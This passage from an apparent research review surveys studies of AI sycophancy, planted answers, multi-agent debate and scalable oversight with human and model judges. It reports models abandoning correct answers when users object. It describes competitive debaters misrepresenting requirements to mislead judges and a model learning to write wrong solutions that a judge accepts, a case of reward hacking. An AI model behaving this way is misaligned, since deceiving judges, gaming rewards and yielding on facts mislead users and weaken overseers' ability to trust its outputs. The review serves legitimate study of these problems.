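It is less clear how much of this the arguments caused. The average flip rate was 48.4 per cent after one sentence and 50.2 per cent after ten, though one would expect ten sentences to be more convincing than one. The prompt may have caused some of the flips. It introduced the argument with "However this reasoning supports another choice to be correct" and then asked, "what is then the correct answer?", which hints that the first answer was wrong. Nikeghbal and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of arguments without social pressure, but they had no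 control in which the model saw the same prompt without an argument, so the figures combine the effect of the argument with the effect of being asked again in a leading way.

The content must have made some difference, because some arguments worked much better than others. For each question, the researchers picked the argument that misled the most models, whichever model wrote it. With these arguments, the flip rate rose from 45.8 to 69.4 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 79.3 to 94.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.1's rate hardly changed, rising from 21.3 to 23.6 per cent. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4 per cent of the chosen arguments, more than any other model. But on average, other models' arguments were about as effective as a model's own, and the flip rate depended far more on which model read the argument than on which wrote it.

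The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes. Longer reasoning might help a model notice the flaw in a bad argument, or might lead it to accept the argument, so these rates may not apply to models as people now use them for difficult questions. The study also challenged only correct answers, so a low flip rate could mean that a model is good at spotting bad arguments or that it resists good and bad arguments alike. Telling these apart would require giving the model good arguments against its wrong answers.

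### Does it matter whose position it was?

Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. The note said that the model had produced the reasoning in an earlier session "when you were asked the same question". This is true but misleading, because it omits that the researchers had told the model to defend that option. The note could reasonably be read to mean that the model had once considered the question and chosen a different answer. That would be some evidence against its current answer, but an argument written on instruction doesn't show that the model ever chose differently.

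The note would be fairer if it included the fact that the model had been told to write the argument. If the extra flips then disappeared, the problem would be missing information about the argument's origin, and users could fix it by labelling such texts properly. If they remained, the model's own words would be influencing it more than they should.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that an answer planted in the prompt can affect a model's judgment without any argument. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then asked again with an added line that attributed a different answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the planted answer as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than its own original answer.

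| Model | Said to be the model's own answer | Said to be the user's | Said to be another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

On a sample of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 80.6 per cent of the time when the line began "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13.3 per cent of the time without "your".

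The other five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were much less suggestible. They adopted an answer presented as their own 12 to 42 per cent of the time, and this rate differed by 5 to 27 points from the rate for an answer presented as another AI's. Newer models might also shift less than GPT-4o after writing an essay, but the Putin study tested only GPT-4o.

After a model adopted a planted answer, Wang and Koch gave it an argument for its original answer. Seven of the eight models usually went back to the original, keeping the planted answer in 26 to 47 per cent of cases, while Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86 per cent. Wang and Koch compare this persistence to the way people stick to a position after committing to it. But each test was a separate request that repeated the planted answer alongside the argument against it, so the models were comparing two pieces of text, with no earlier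 commitment carried over.

These dilemmas have no correct answers, so a model that adopts a planted answer is inconsistent but not necessarily wrong. The same tendency can be useful, since showing a model its earlier correct answer again can protect it against bad advice.

### How long does the change last?

Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each task, so they don't know whether the shift would fade if the user changed the subject. Starting a new conversation should remove it completely, because chatting with a model does not change its parameters, the numbers developers set during training. Lehr and colleagues relied on this when they switched off ChatGPT's memory so that one essay could not affect the next conversation. With memory on, a chatbot can bring text from old conversations into new ones, so an old essay could influence an answer months later, but only because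 the model is reading it again.

Changing a model's opinions permanently would require training it, perhaps on the one-sided essays it had written. None of these researchers did that, so their results don't show whether a model trained on its own essays would give the assigned answer without an essay in its context.

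## Do assigned sides make the outcome of a debate more or less accurate?

Whether assigned sides improve accuracy depends on the purpose of the debate. When models debate to find an answer themselves, they have to reason well, and assigning one of them to disagree has usually made the result less accurate. When two models argue opposite sides for a less informed judge, only the judge has to reach the right answer. The judge often does better after hearing both models than after hearing only one, because the opponent can expose flaws in a case for the wrong answer.

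### What each debater is rewarded for

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of debate by the debaters' goals. Suppose debaters A and B disagree about whether a piece of work contains a mistake. Their answers are a and b, the judge's verdict is v, and the correct answer is y. X is what the judge knows at the start, M is everything the debaters have written so far, and m is a debater's next message.

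In competitive debate, the debaters have opposite assigned answers, and each one's reward is the probability that the judge picks its own:

reward for A = P(v = a | m, X, M), reward for B = P(v = b | m, X, M)

The correct answer y appears in neither formula, so a convincing falsehood pays as well as a convincing truth. In consensus-seeking debate, both debaters get the same reward, the probability that they agree:

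reward for each = P(a = b | X, M)

Here too y is missing, and the debaters can earn the full reward by agreeing on a wrong answer. Only collaborative debate rewards information about the truth:

reward for each = I(y; m | X, M)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about y. If the judge considers two answers equally likely and a quotation removes all doubt about which is correct, the quotation provides one bit of information, whereas repeating an earlier point provides none.

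Chen and colleagues prove that competition does not guarantee improvement, even with an ideal judge. If the judge ignores both debaters, nothing they write affects their rewards, so they lose nothing by writing noise. A judge who receives only noise is right to ignore it. Neither the judge nor either debater gains by changing their behavior alone, so the debate can stay in this state.

Part of the ranking of the three kinds of debate comes from how they are defined, because the proof uses the stable outcome that is worst for the judge for competitive debate and the best one for the other two. The proof also implies only that an ideal judge might gain nothing, not that a real judge would do worse than without a debate. The evidence that real judges do worse comes from experiments, in which the debaters earned no rewards and were only given these goals in their prompts.

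### How competitive debaters misled the judge

In the main experiments, two models debated whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake, and a copy of the first model judged. The responses were maths problems that had to meet a list of requirements, fact checks, and judgements about whether a question could be answered.

The researchers scored the verdicts with F2, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of mistaken responses that the judge flags). With precision P and recall R, F2 = 5PR / (4P + R). Recall counts for more, so a precision of 50 per cent with a recall of 90 per cent gives a score of 78, while swapping the two values gives 55. The table shows F2 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs.

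| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better of the two models alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored far below the better single model every time. The other two kinds of debate scored close to each other, and neither beat GPT-4o-mini alone when the debate paired that model with the weaker Mistral Small. In a single run that paired GPT-4o-mini with a stronger opponent, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, competitive debate scored only 24.9, though the two models scored 82.2 and 74.1 alone.

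Most of the loss was in recall, meaning the judge missed mistakes. In the transcripts, competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and used an overconfident tone, such as calling something "fundamentally flawed". An independent rater examined the cases where the models had initially disagreed and found that competitive debates had the largest share of claims that the evidence contradicted. More rounds of competitive debate made the verdicts worse.

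F2 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a judge that flags too much can still score well on it. If 60 per cent of the responses contained mistakes, a judge that flagged all of them would score 88. But competitive debate also scored lower than collaborative debate for all six pairs of models on a measure that weights precision and recall equally. It could also reduce plain accuracy. On school maths problems, two small models in competitive debate got 88.4 per cent right with a budget of four model calls but only 47.4 per cent with eight. The better of the two models scored about 91 per cent on its own.

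The experiment comes close to testing assigned sides, because models in the competitive format had to debate every response, even when both had given the same answer. One of them then had to argue for an answer neither had reached. In the collaborative format, models skipped the debate when they agreed. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debaters do the same, scores improved but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair. So having to invent a disagreement explains only part of the harm.

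The rest could come from the instruction to win or from other differences, since the collaborative prompts told debaters to look for weaknesses in their own claims and to state calibrated confidence. Chen and colleagues did not test debaters that had assigned sides but no instruction to win.

### The contrarian that was told to agree

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024), first published in 2023, reports an early experiment in which an "angel" answered a question, a "devil" disputed the answer, and a judge decided. With GPT-3.5 in all the roles, the final answer was on average worse than the angel's first one. The researchers then varied the amount of opposition directly by adding a line to the devil's prompt, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and changing X.

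On 376 questions from American medical licensing exams, raising the level of agreement between the debaters improved accuracy by about 15 per cent. With agreement set to 90 per cent, the debate format went from the least to the most accurate of those tested on a larger set of medical questions. On 50 arithmetic questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer, more disagreement helped instead. The setting that worked for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4, but not for Mixtral 8x7B.

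A little algebra shows why both patterns make sense. Suppose the first model is right with probability p. An opponent that always disagrees overturns a correct answer with probability h, and turns a wrong answer into the correct one with probability g. The opponent raises accuracy only if

(1 − p) × g > p × h

If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, a devil's advocate improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones. If the model is right half the time, the first rate only has to be higher than the second. Alone, GPT-3.5 got about 60 per cent of the medical questions right and about half of the trick sums, where the tempting answer also contained a real error for the devil's advocate to object to. A compulsory opponent is therefore most useful where the first answer is often wrong, and it becomes harder to justify as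 the model improves.

More recent results fit this. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of debate methods, tested nine models on questions about knowledge, mathematics, medicine and science, some with images. It includes the same kind of angel-and-devil format. The table gives average accuracy on the seven sets of text questions, with 500 questions sampled from each. In the free debate, three copies of a model read one another's answers and could revise their own.

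| Model | One direct answer | Majority of five answers | Free debate | Debate with a built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

The format with a built-in opponent was less accurate than a single direct answer in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and question set. Four of the five exceptions were in mathematics, where the model can check an objection by redoing the calculation. But one of the largest losses was also in mathematics, where Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 40.6 per cent on a set of competition problems.

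Free debate did better on average than one direct answer, but a simple majority vote provided much of the same gain. Some of the gain may come simply from answering again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models changed 37 per cent of their answers to disputed questions even when they saw nothing from their peers.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting logic that disrupts the reasoning. The formats also differ in the number of models, the number of rounds and how they settle the final answer, so we can't tell from the table how much of the loss comes from the opponent. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might dismiss a bad objection more easily.

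### Why a false side can help a judge

The second use addresses scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of a system that knows more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They reasoned that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

If a model argues that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a judge who doesn't know the answer might believe it. An opponent arguing for Canberra can point out that parliament sits there, and the judge can ask the first model about that. The first model's argument is still misleading, but the judge now has the fact that the model left out.

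In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single consultant by convention defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. If the consultant is equally persuasive either way, its influence cancels out, and a judge who always believes it will be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors in an earlier study of human consultants to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

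In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. Debate does better in these comparisons partly because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Someone who asks a chatbot a question also hears only one side, but a good chatbot is right far more than half the time.

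### COVID-19 claims and human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 on which people already had strong opinions. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. The 68 judges, chosen from 650 candidates, were split equally between people with mainstream views on the disease and people with sceptical ones.

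Mainstream views didn't guarantee correct answers. For example, someone who believes masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

Each judge rated a claim as true or false, then took part in three rounds of either debate, with two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides, or consultancy, with a single copy defending an assigned answer. The models could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

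The consultancy average combines two large and opposite effects. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants that agreed with the judge's first answer and those that disagreed. Pooling those figures shows the separate effects of correct and incorrect consultants.

| What the judge heard | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
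| A consultant defending the correct answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| A consultant defending the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

Judges' accuracy suffered badly when a consultant argued for an assigned false answer and nobody replied. A consultant defending the true answer helped judges much more than a debate did. If judges always responded as they did here, a consultant that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time would have led to better verdicts than the debates. This is only a rough estimate, because questions a model gets wrong by itself are probably harder to judge than questions on which researchers told it to be wrong. Still, it suggests that debate protects judges from a wrong consultant but leaves them less accurate than they would be with a correct one.

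Debate helped both groups about equally, raising accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent among mainstream judges and from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent among sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent but raised the sceptics' from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent. Mainstream judges were therefore 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

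Much of the difference came from judges who started with the correct answer. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

Judges also estimated their chances of being right more accurately after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). A judge who always said "50 per cent" would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies.

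### Human judges and model judges

In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate again corrected human judges and consultancy did not, but the results for model judges were mixed. The 100 pairs of statements concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person judged only one case, after each debater had made three contributions of up to 100 words.

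The rise in human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks. These judges started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so merely making them doubt their answers would have raised their accuracy, and they finished only moderately above 50 per cent. The consultancy group started ten points higher and had less room to improve. However, the other human groups changed in the same direction. When the researchers combined judges' verdicts by vote after the debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent.

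Model judges without an assigned belief started from a very different position, as the table shows.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancies, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, so hearing only one speaker did not prevent a decline. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so the false debater had far more correct verdicts to overturn than the true debater had wrong ones to fix. The opposite was true for the human judges, who started with more wrong verdicts than correct ones.

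To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues used the system prompt to give models a true or false belief about each topic. This lowered their starting accuracy to between 50 and 54 per cent. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3 to 60.1), but hardly changed that of the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when it had a false belief fell slightly, from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent.

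The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is therefore a little too sweeping. Giving a model judge a belief in its system prompt is also close to assigning it a stance. If the model keeps that belief after a good counter-argument, it may be failing to learn, or it may be following its instructions, which the human judges did not have. In Rahman and colleagues' study, model judges with human-like personas reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8 per cent for models without personas.

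### When debaters choose their answer

There might be no need to assign a model a falsehood if models could choose what to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closest to comparing assigned and chosen sides on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater or consultant on nine sets of questions, and four models acted as judges.

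When models were assigned answers to defend, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Judges were also more accurate after debates than when answering alone if the debaters could read an article that the judges could not see. Without that advantage, debate usually helped little or not at all.

Kenton and colleagues tested chosen answers by having the consultant, or one of the debaters (the protagonist), defend the answer the model would have given by itself. That answer was correct for 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of question. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were much better at noticing when the protagonist was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

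However, the models never chose which answer to defend. To reduce the need for new data, the researchers took the transcripts with assigned answers and kept those in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a model defends an answer it agrees with, rather than one it was free to choose.

The filtering also changes the mix of questions. Judges were less accurate when a consultant defended its own wrong answer than when researchers had assigned wrong answers at random. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions consultants got wrong were harder, though another possible explanation is that models argue more convincingly for wrong answers they would give themselves.

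In a post from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose which position to defend on programming and logic tasks, using GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B with weaker judges. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate verdicts in four and more accurate verdicts in one. Showing the judge the proposed solutions without the arguments generally led to verdicts at least as accurate as those from either method.

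Debate reduced judges' accuracy most when both debaters were wrong. In such cases on the programming task with two GPT-5-mini debaters, judges were right 11 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 62 per cent after consultancies. The judges apparently assumed that one of the two confident opponents had to be right. Assigning the only two possible answers to opposite sides guarantees this, but these debates had no such guarantee. Real tasks often have none either, because nobody can ensure that one debater defends the correct answer to an open problem without already knowing that answer.

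*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a later experiment that replaced the second debater with a critic. One model proposed and defended its own solution, and the critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, this improved verdicts over consultancy by about 14 to 16 points on a measure of how well the judge recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

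The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and on the programming tasks a second consultant couldn't replace the critic. The critic exposed wrong answers even though it was free to agree, which weakens the case for assigned sides. But the experiment didn't include a critic that had to disagree, so it cannot show which kind works better.

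None of these experiments isolates the effect of choosing a side. Carro and colleagues (2025) let one debater choose and gave its opponent the remaining side, but asked moral and opinion questions, so the judge could not be right or wrong. A proper test would have a model choose an answer and debate for it, then repeat the debate with researchers assigning it that answer. With the question, answer and model unchanged, any difference in the judge's accuracy would have to come from the choice.

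### What the judge gains and what the debater loses

A judge's accuracy can rise while the debaters' text gets worse. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, the debaters had to keep every argument consistent with a general true or false position on the topic. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have moved towards the same conclusion. The rule gave the judge a clear contrast, but it made one debater argue consistently for a falsehood.

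That drawback matters little if people use only the judge's verdict. It matters more if someone quotes the losing side's argument elsewhere, or if people rely on the debaters' own answers, as they do in the first use. The experiments with human judges measured the judges, not the debaters, so they can't show whether defending the false side made a model reason worse. The judge also can't rely on the debaters to warn that their case is weak, since both sides tend to overestimate their chances of winning.

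Practising a role many times in training may change how a model behaves afterwards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version of the training, the model wrote solutions, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted them. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking.

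In the debate version, a second copy criticised each solution before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. If six of eight votes accepted the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This reward therefore committed the critic to opposing the solution, even in runs where it was prompted to confirm correct solutions.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the reward came from the true answers. It then held up through many further steps of training, whereas it fell after its peak without a critic. The same model learned both roles, and it still got better at writing solutions while spending half its training attacking them.

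In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

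## How often do models give up correct answers when a user objects?

In the most recent large test, all 15 models gave up some of their correct answers about climate science when challenged. UNESCO ran the test with University College London and presented the results in November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers first simply disagreed with the models' correct answers, then claimed expertise, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Some models came to agree with falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change.

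Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users objected. Without objections, the best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style questions correctly. A model that started at 90 per cent and lost 33 points would have given up about 37 per cent of its correct answers.

Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. (Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, says eight in ten models changed their responses, which is a different claim and probably a misreading.) In the example above, about 26 of the 33 points would be lost at the first objection and about 7 later. The mild objection always came first, when all the easily changed answers were still available, and the fabricated evidence was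 tried only on answers that survived it. The result therefore does not show that mild disagreement works better than fabricated evidence. To compare the two, researchers would have to start separate conversations with each.

Global Issues gives no rates for individual models. It also mentions no matched control, so some of the answers may have changed even without an objection. It is unclear whether the range of 31 to 35 points covers the 15 models or several sets of questions. If it covers the models, they are surprisingly similar, because other tests find very large differences between models.

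### Objections that continue for several turns

Hong, Byun and colleagues' benchmark, which includes the assigned debates described earlier, measures how long a model keeps its position under pressure from a user. They tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 in five-turn conversations, with GPT-4o judging whether each reply kept to the expected position. The first measure, turn of flip, is the average number of replies a model gives before one departs from that position, so a model that never departs scores 5. The second, number of flips, counts how often the model switches position from one reply to the next.

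If a model holds its position twice, gives in, recovers, and gives in again, its turn of flip is 2 and its number of flips is 3. A model that holds twice and then gives in for good also has a turn of flip of 2, but only 1 flip. A model that is wrong in all five replies never switches, so its number of flips is 0, the same as for a model that is right throughout. The number of flips therefore means little without the turn of flip.

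Only one of the three scenarios has correct answers. It uses 200 questions that each contain a false assumption that the model should point out. The user then asks for clarification, repeats the false claim more confidently, offers an anecdote and finally expresses disbelief. The table compares the results with those for the assigned debates. Hong and colleagues report the number of flips only for the debates.

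| Model | Turn of flip, false assumptions | Turn of flip, assigned debates | Number of flips, assigned debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.93 | 0.83 | 2.63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.35 | 4.90 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 4.67 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.92 | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| o3-mini | 2.98 | 4.97 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.21 | 4.85 | 0.08 |

Most of these models kept an assigned side for nearly the whole conversation but accepted a false assumption after two or three replies. The two scores are not directly comparable. In the debates, the prompt specified which side to defend, and the user only repeated that they disagreed. In the other scenario, the model had to detect the false assumption by itself and scored 0 if its first reply missed it.

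A model could miss a false assumption through lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy. Hong and colleagues therefore asked the models directly about the assumptions they had failed to point out. Depending on the model, 51 to 75 per cent of these assumptions were correctly identified as false. The models often had the relevant knowledge, but a lack of it may explain a quarter to a half of these failures, so the scores overstate how quickly models abandon correct information they have.

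Within each model family, larger versions generally held out longer. Reasoning models also did better than comparable chat models. When they did give in, they usually set out a structured argument first, whereas chat models tended to agree at once.

Hong and colleagues also conclude that training models to be good assistants makes them more sycophantic. In the debates, Llama 3.1 8B kept its side after one objection 94 per cent of the time before this training and 45 per cent after it. But Qwen2.5 72B's rate rose from 89 to 100 per cent. Models without this training also tend to repeat their previous output, which would count as firmness in this test.

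### What a flip rate leaves out

The simplest way to object is to challenge an answer without suggesting another. In their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models in five such ways and found, like Sharma and colleagues, that models abandoned correct answers. Such challenges have much less effect on recent models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that asking "Are you sure?" raised the share of changed answers by less than 3 percentage points on average.

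That figure is not an ordinary flip rate. Huang and Zhang replayed short conversations about 760,000 times. Each contained a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. In the matched control, they deleted the user's line and left everything else identical. The effect of a line is

effect = flip rate with the line − flip rate with the line deleted

averaged over the questions. Most earlier challenge tests had no such control.

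In a hypothetical example, three models each answer 100 questions that have two possible answers, and each model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A user then objects to every answer.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned (of 80) | 27 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Flip rate after the objection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Flip rate with the objection deleted | 4% | 24% | 4% |
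| Effect of the objection | 26 points | 6 points | 26 points |
| Accuracy after the objection | 56% | 70% | 86% |

All three models change 30 per cent of their answers when a user objects. Model B changes almost as many when nobody objects, so it is more unstable than sycophantic. Objections raise the rate by 26 points over this control for both Model A and Model C, so distinguishing them requires knowing which answers were correct. Model A gives in to the user, while Model C seems to recheck its work and becomes more accurate.

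Real models can be as unstable as Model B. On the hardest arithmetic problems in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers when the user had not objected. Anyone using an uncorrected flip rate would have attributed all of those changes to the user's objection.

### Stating an opinion and disputing an answer

Most of Huang and Zhang's questions were about 240 short moral scenarios, such as whether someone did wrong by pouring water on an open wound to clean it. Huang and Zhang did not treat any answer as correct, so these results show how far a user moves a model's verdict, not how often the model makes a mistake.

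The user's line gave no reasons, unlike the written arguments that made models reverse their answers in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment. In one group of lines, the user stated the opposite opinion, for example "I'm fairly confident this was wrong". In another, the user disputed the answer without stating a verdict, for example "I don't think your answer is right". The table shows how these two lines affected the two models that each line moved most.

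| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

A benchmark that used only the first line would make Sonnet 4.6 look almost immune and GPT-5 mini highly sycophantic. One that used only the second would show the reverse. Neither line had much effect on two other models. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer only twice in 24,000 replays.

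Huang and Zhang compared how ten of the models ranked under each line, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. (GPT-6 Astra was added to the study too late to be included.) The rankings were similar across opinions at three levels of confidence, with an average correlation of 0.82, and across three polite disputes, with an average of 0.88. The average correlation between an opinion and a dispute was −0.01. This pattern largely held when the researchers reworded every line and used 80 new scenarios.

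This is odd because each scenario had only two possible verdicts. A user who disputes "acceptable" has in effect said "wrong", so a dispute and a stated opinion give the model nearly the same information. The models must be responding to the user's phrasing. Perhaps a stated opinion gives them a verdict to adopt, while a dispute prompts some models to reconsider. But the lines also differed in how confident they sounded, and the experiment did not separate the effect of confidence from that of stating an opinion or disputing the verdict.

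More confident users did not always have more effect. Opposite opinions moved Sonnet 5 by 18.5 points when the user was hesitant, 25.8 when fairly confident and 31.2 when certain. For Haiku 4.5, the effect shrank as the user's confidence rose, from 35.6 to 14.4 to 10.8 points. Tests that apply pressure in a fixed order, from mild to strong, rely on the assumption that every model responds like Sonnet 5.

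The form of the question also affects the results. In the results above, models wrote a short free reply that ended in a verdict. When they had to answer yes or no instead, the average correlation between opinions and disputes rose from about zero to 0.65. Part of this rise came from a bias toward "no". A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of "Was the action wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?", but under pressure several models said "no" to both more often. If a test asks only the first question, a "no" looks like a changed answer from a model that had called the action wrong, but like an unchanged answer from one that had called it acceptable. When Huang and Zhang counted only flips that required a "yes", the correlation was 0.34.

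### Undecided answers move most

A model's flip rate also depends on how many of the questions it finds difficult to decide. Huang and Zhang put each scenario to each model 21 times without any pressure. If p is the share of replies that give one of the two verdicts, the model's indecision is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

This measure is 0 if all 21 replies agree and 1 if they split evenly. A split of 17 to 4 gives about 0.38, and the researchers treated scenarios scoring 0.35 or higher as close to undecided. On average, a fairly confident opposite opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on these scenarios than on those where all 21 replies agreed. For the dispute, the difference was 36.5 points. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where its replies were most evenly split, compared with 25.5 overall.

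This is expected under Yao and colleagues' account, in which the same pressure changes a model's answer when the model slightly prefers it to the alternative, but not when the preference is strong. It is also not clearly a fault, since a user's considered opinion is some evidence when a model is evenly split.

Changes to settled verdicts are harder to defend. Sonnet 5 still shifted by 17.5 points on scenarios where all its replies had agreed. For the three models most affected by opinions, these settled scenarios accounted for 53 to 61 per cent of the total effect because there were so many of them. For example, if 200 settled scenarios have an effect of 10 points and 40 unsettled ones have an effect of 50, the overall effect is 16.7 points and each group contributes half. The same model would score differently on a different mix of questions, so a sycophancy score should be reported with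 the effects on settled and unsettled questions and the number of each.

### Does written reasoning protect an answer?

Huang and Zhang tested whether a model defends an answer better when it has written out its reasons. They inserted answers into the conversation, some with only a verdict and others with a rationale that the same model had generated for that side.

Without any pressure, the rationale made an answer more stable. In one test, the researchers planted the verdict that a model gave less often. A model that ignored the planted text would have returned to its usual verdict 79 per cent of the time. Models returned to it about 42 per cent of the time when the planted verdict had no rationale, and about 31 per cent when it had one. Doubling the length of the rationale lowered the rate only slightly, to 29 per cent.

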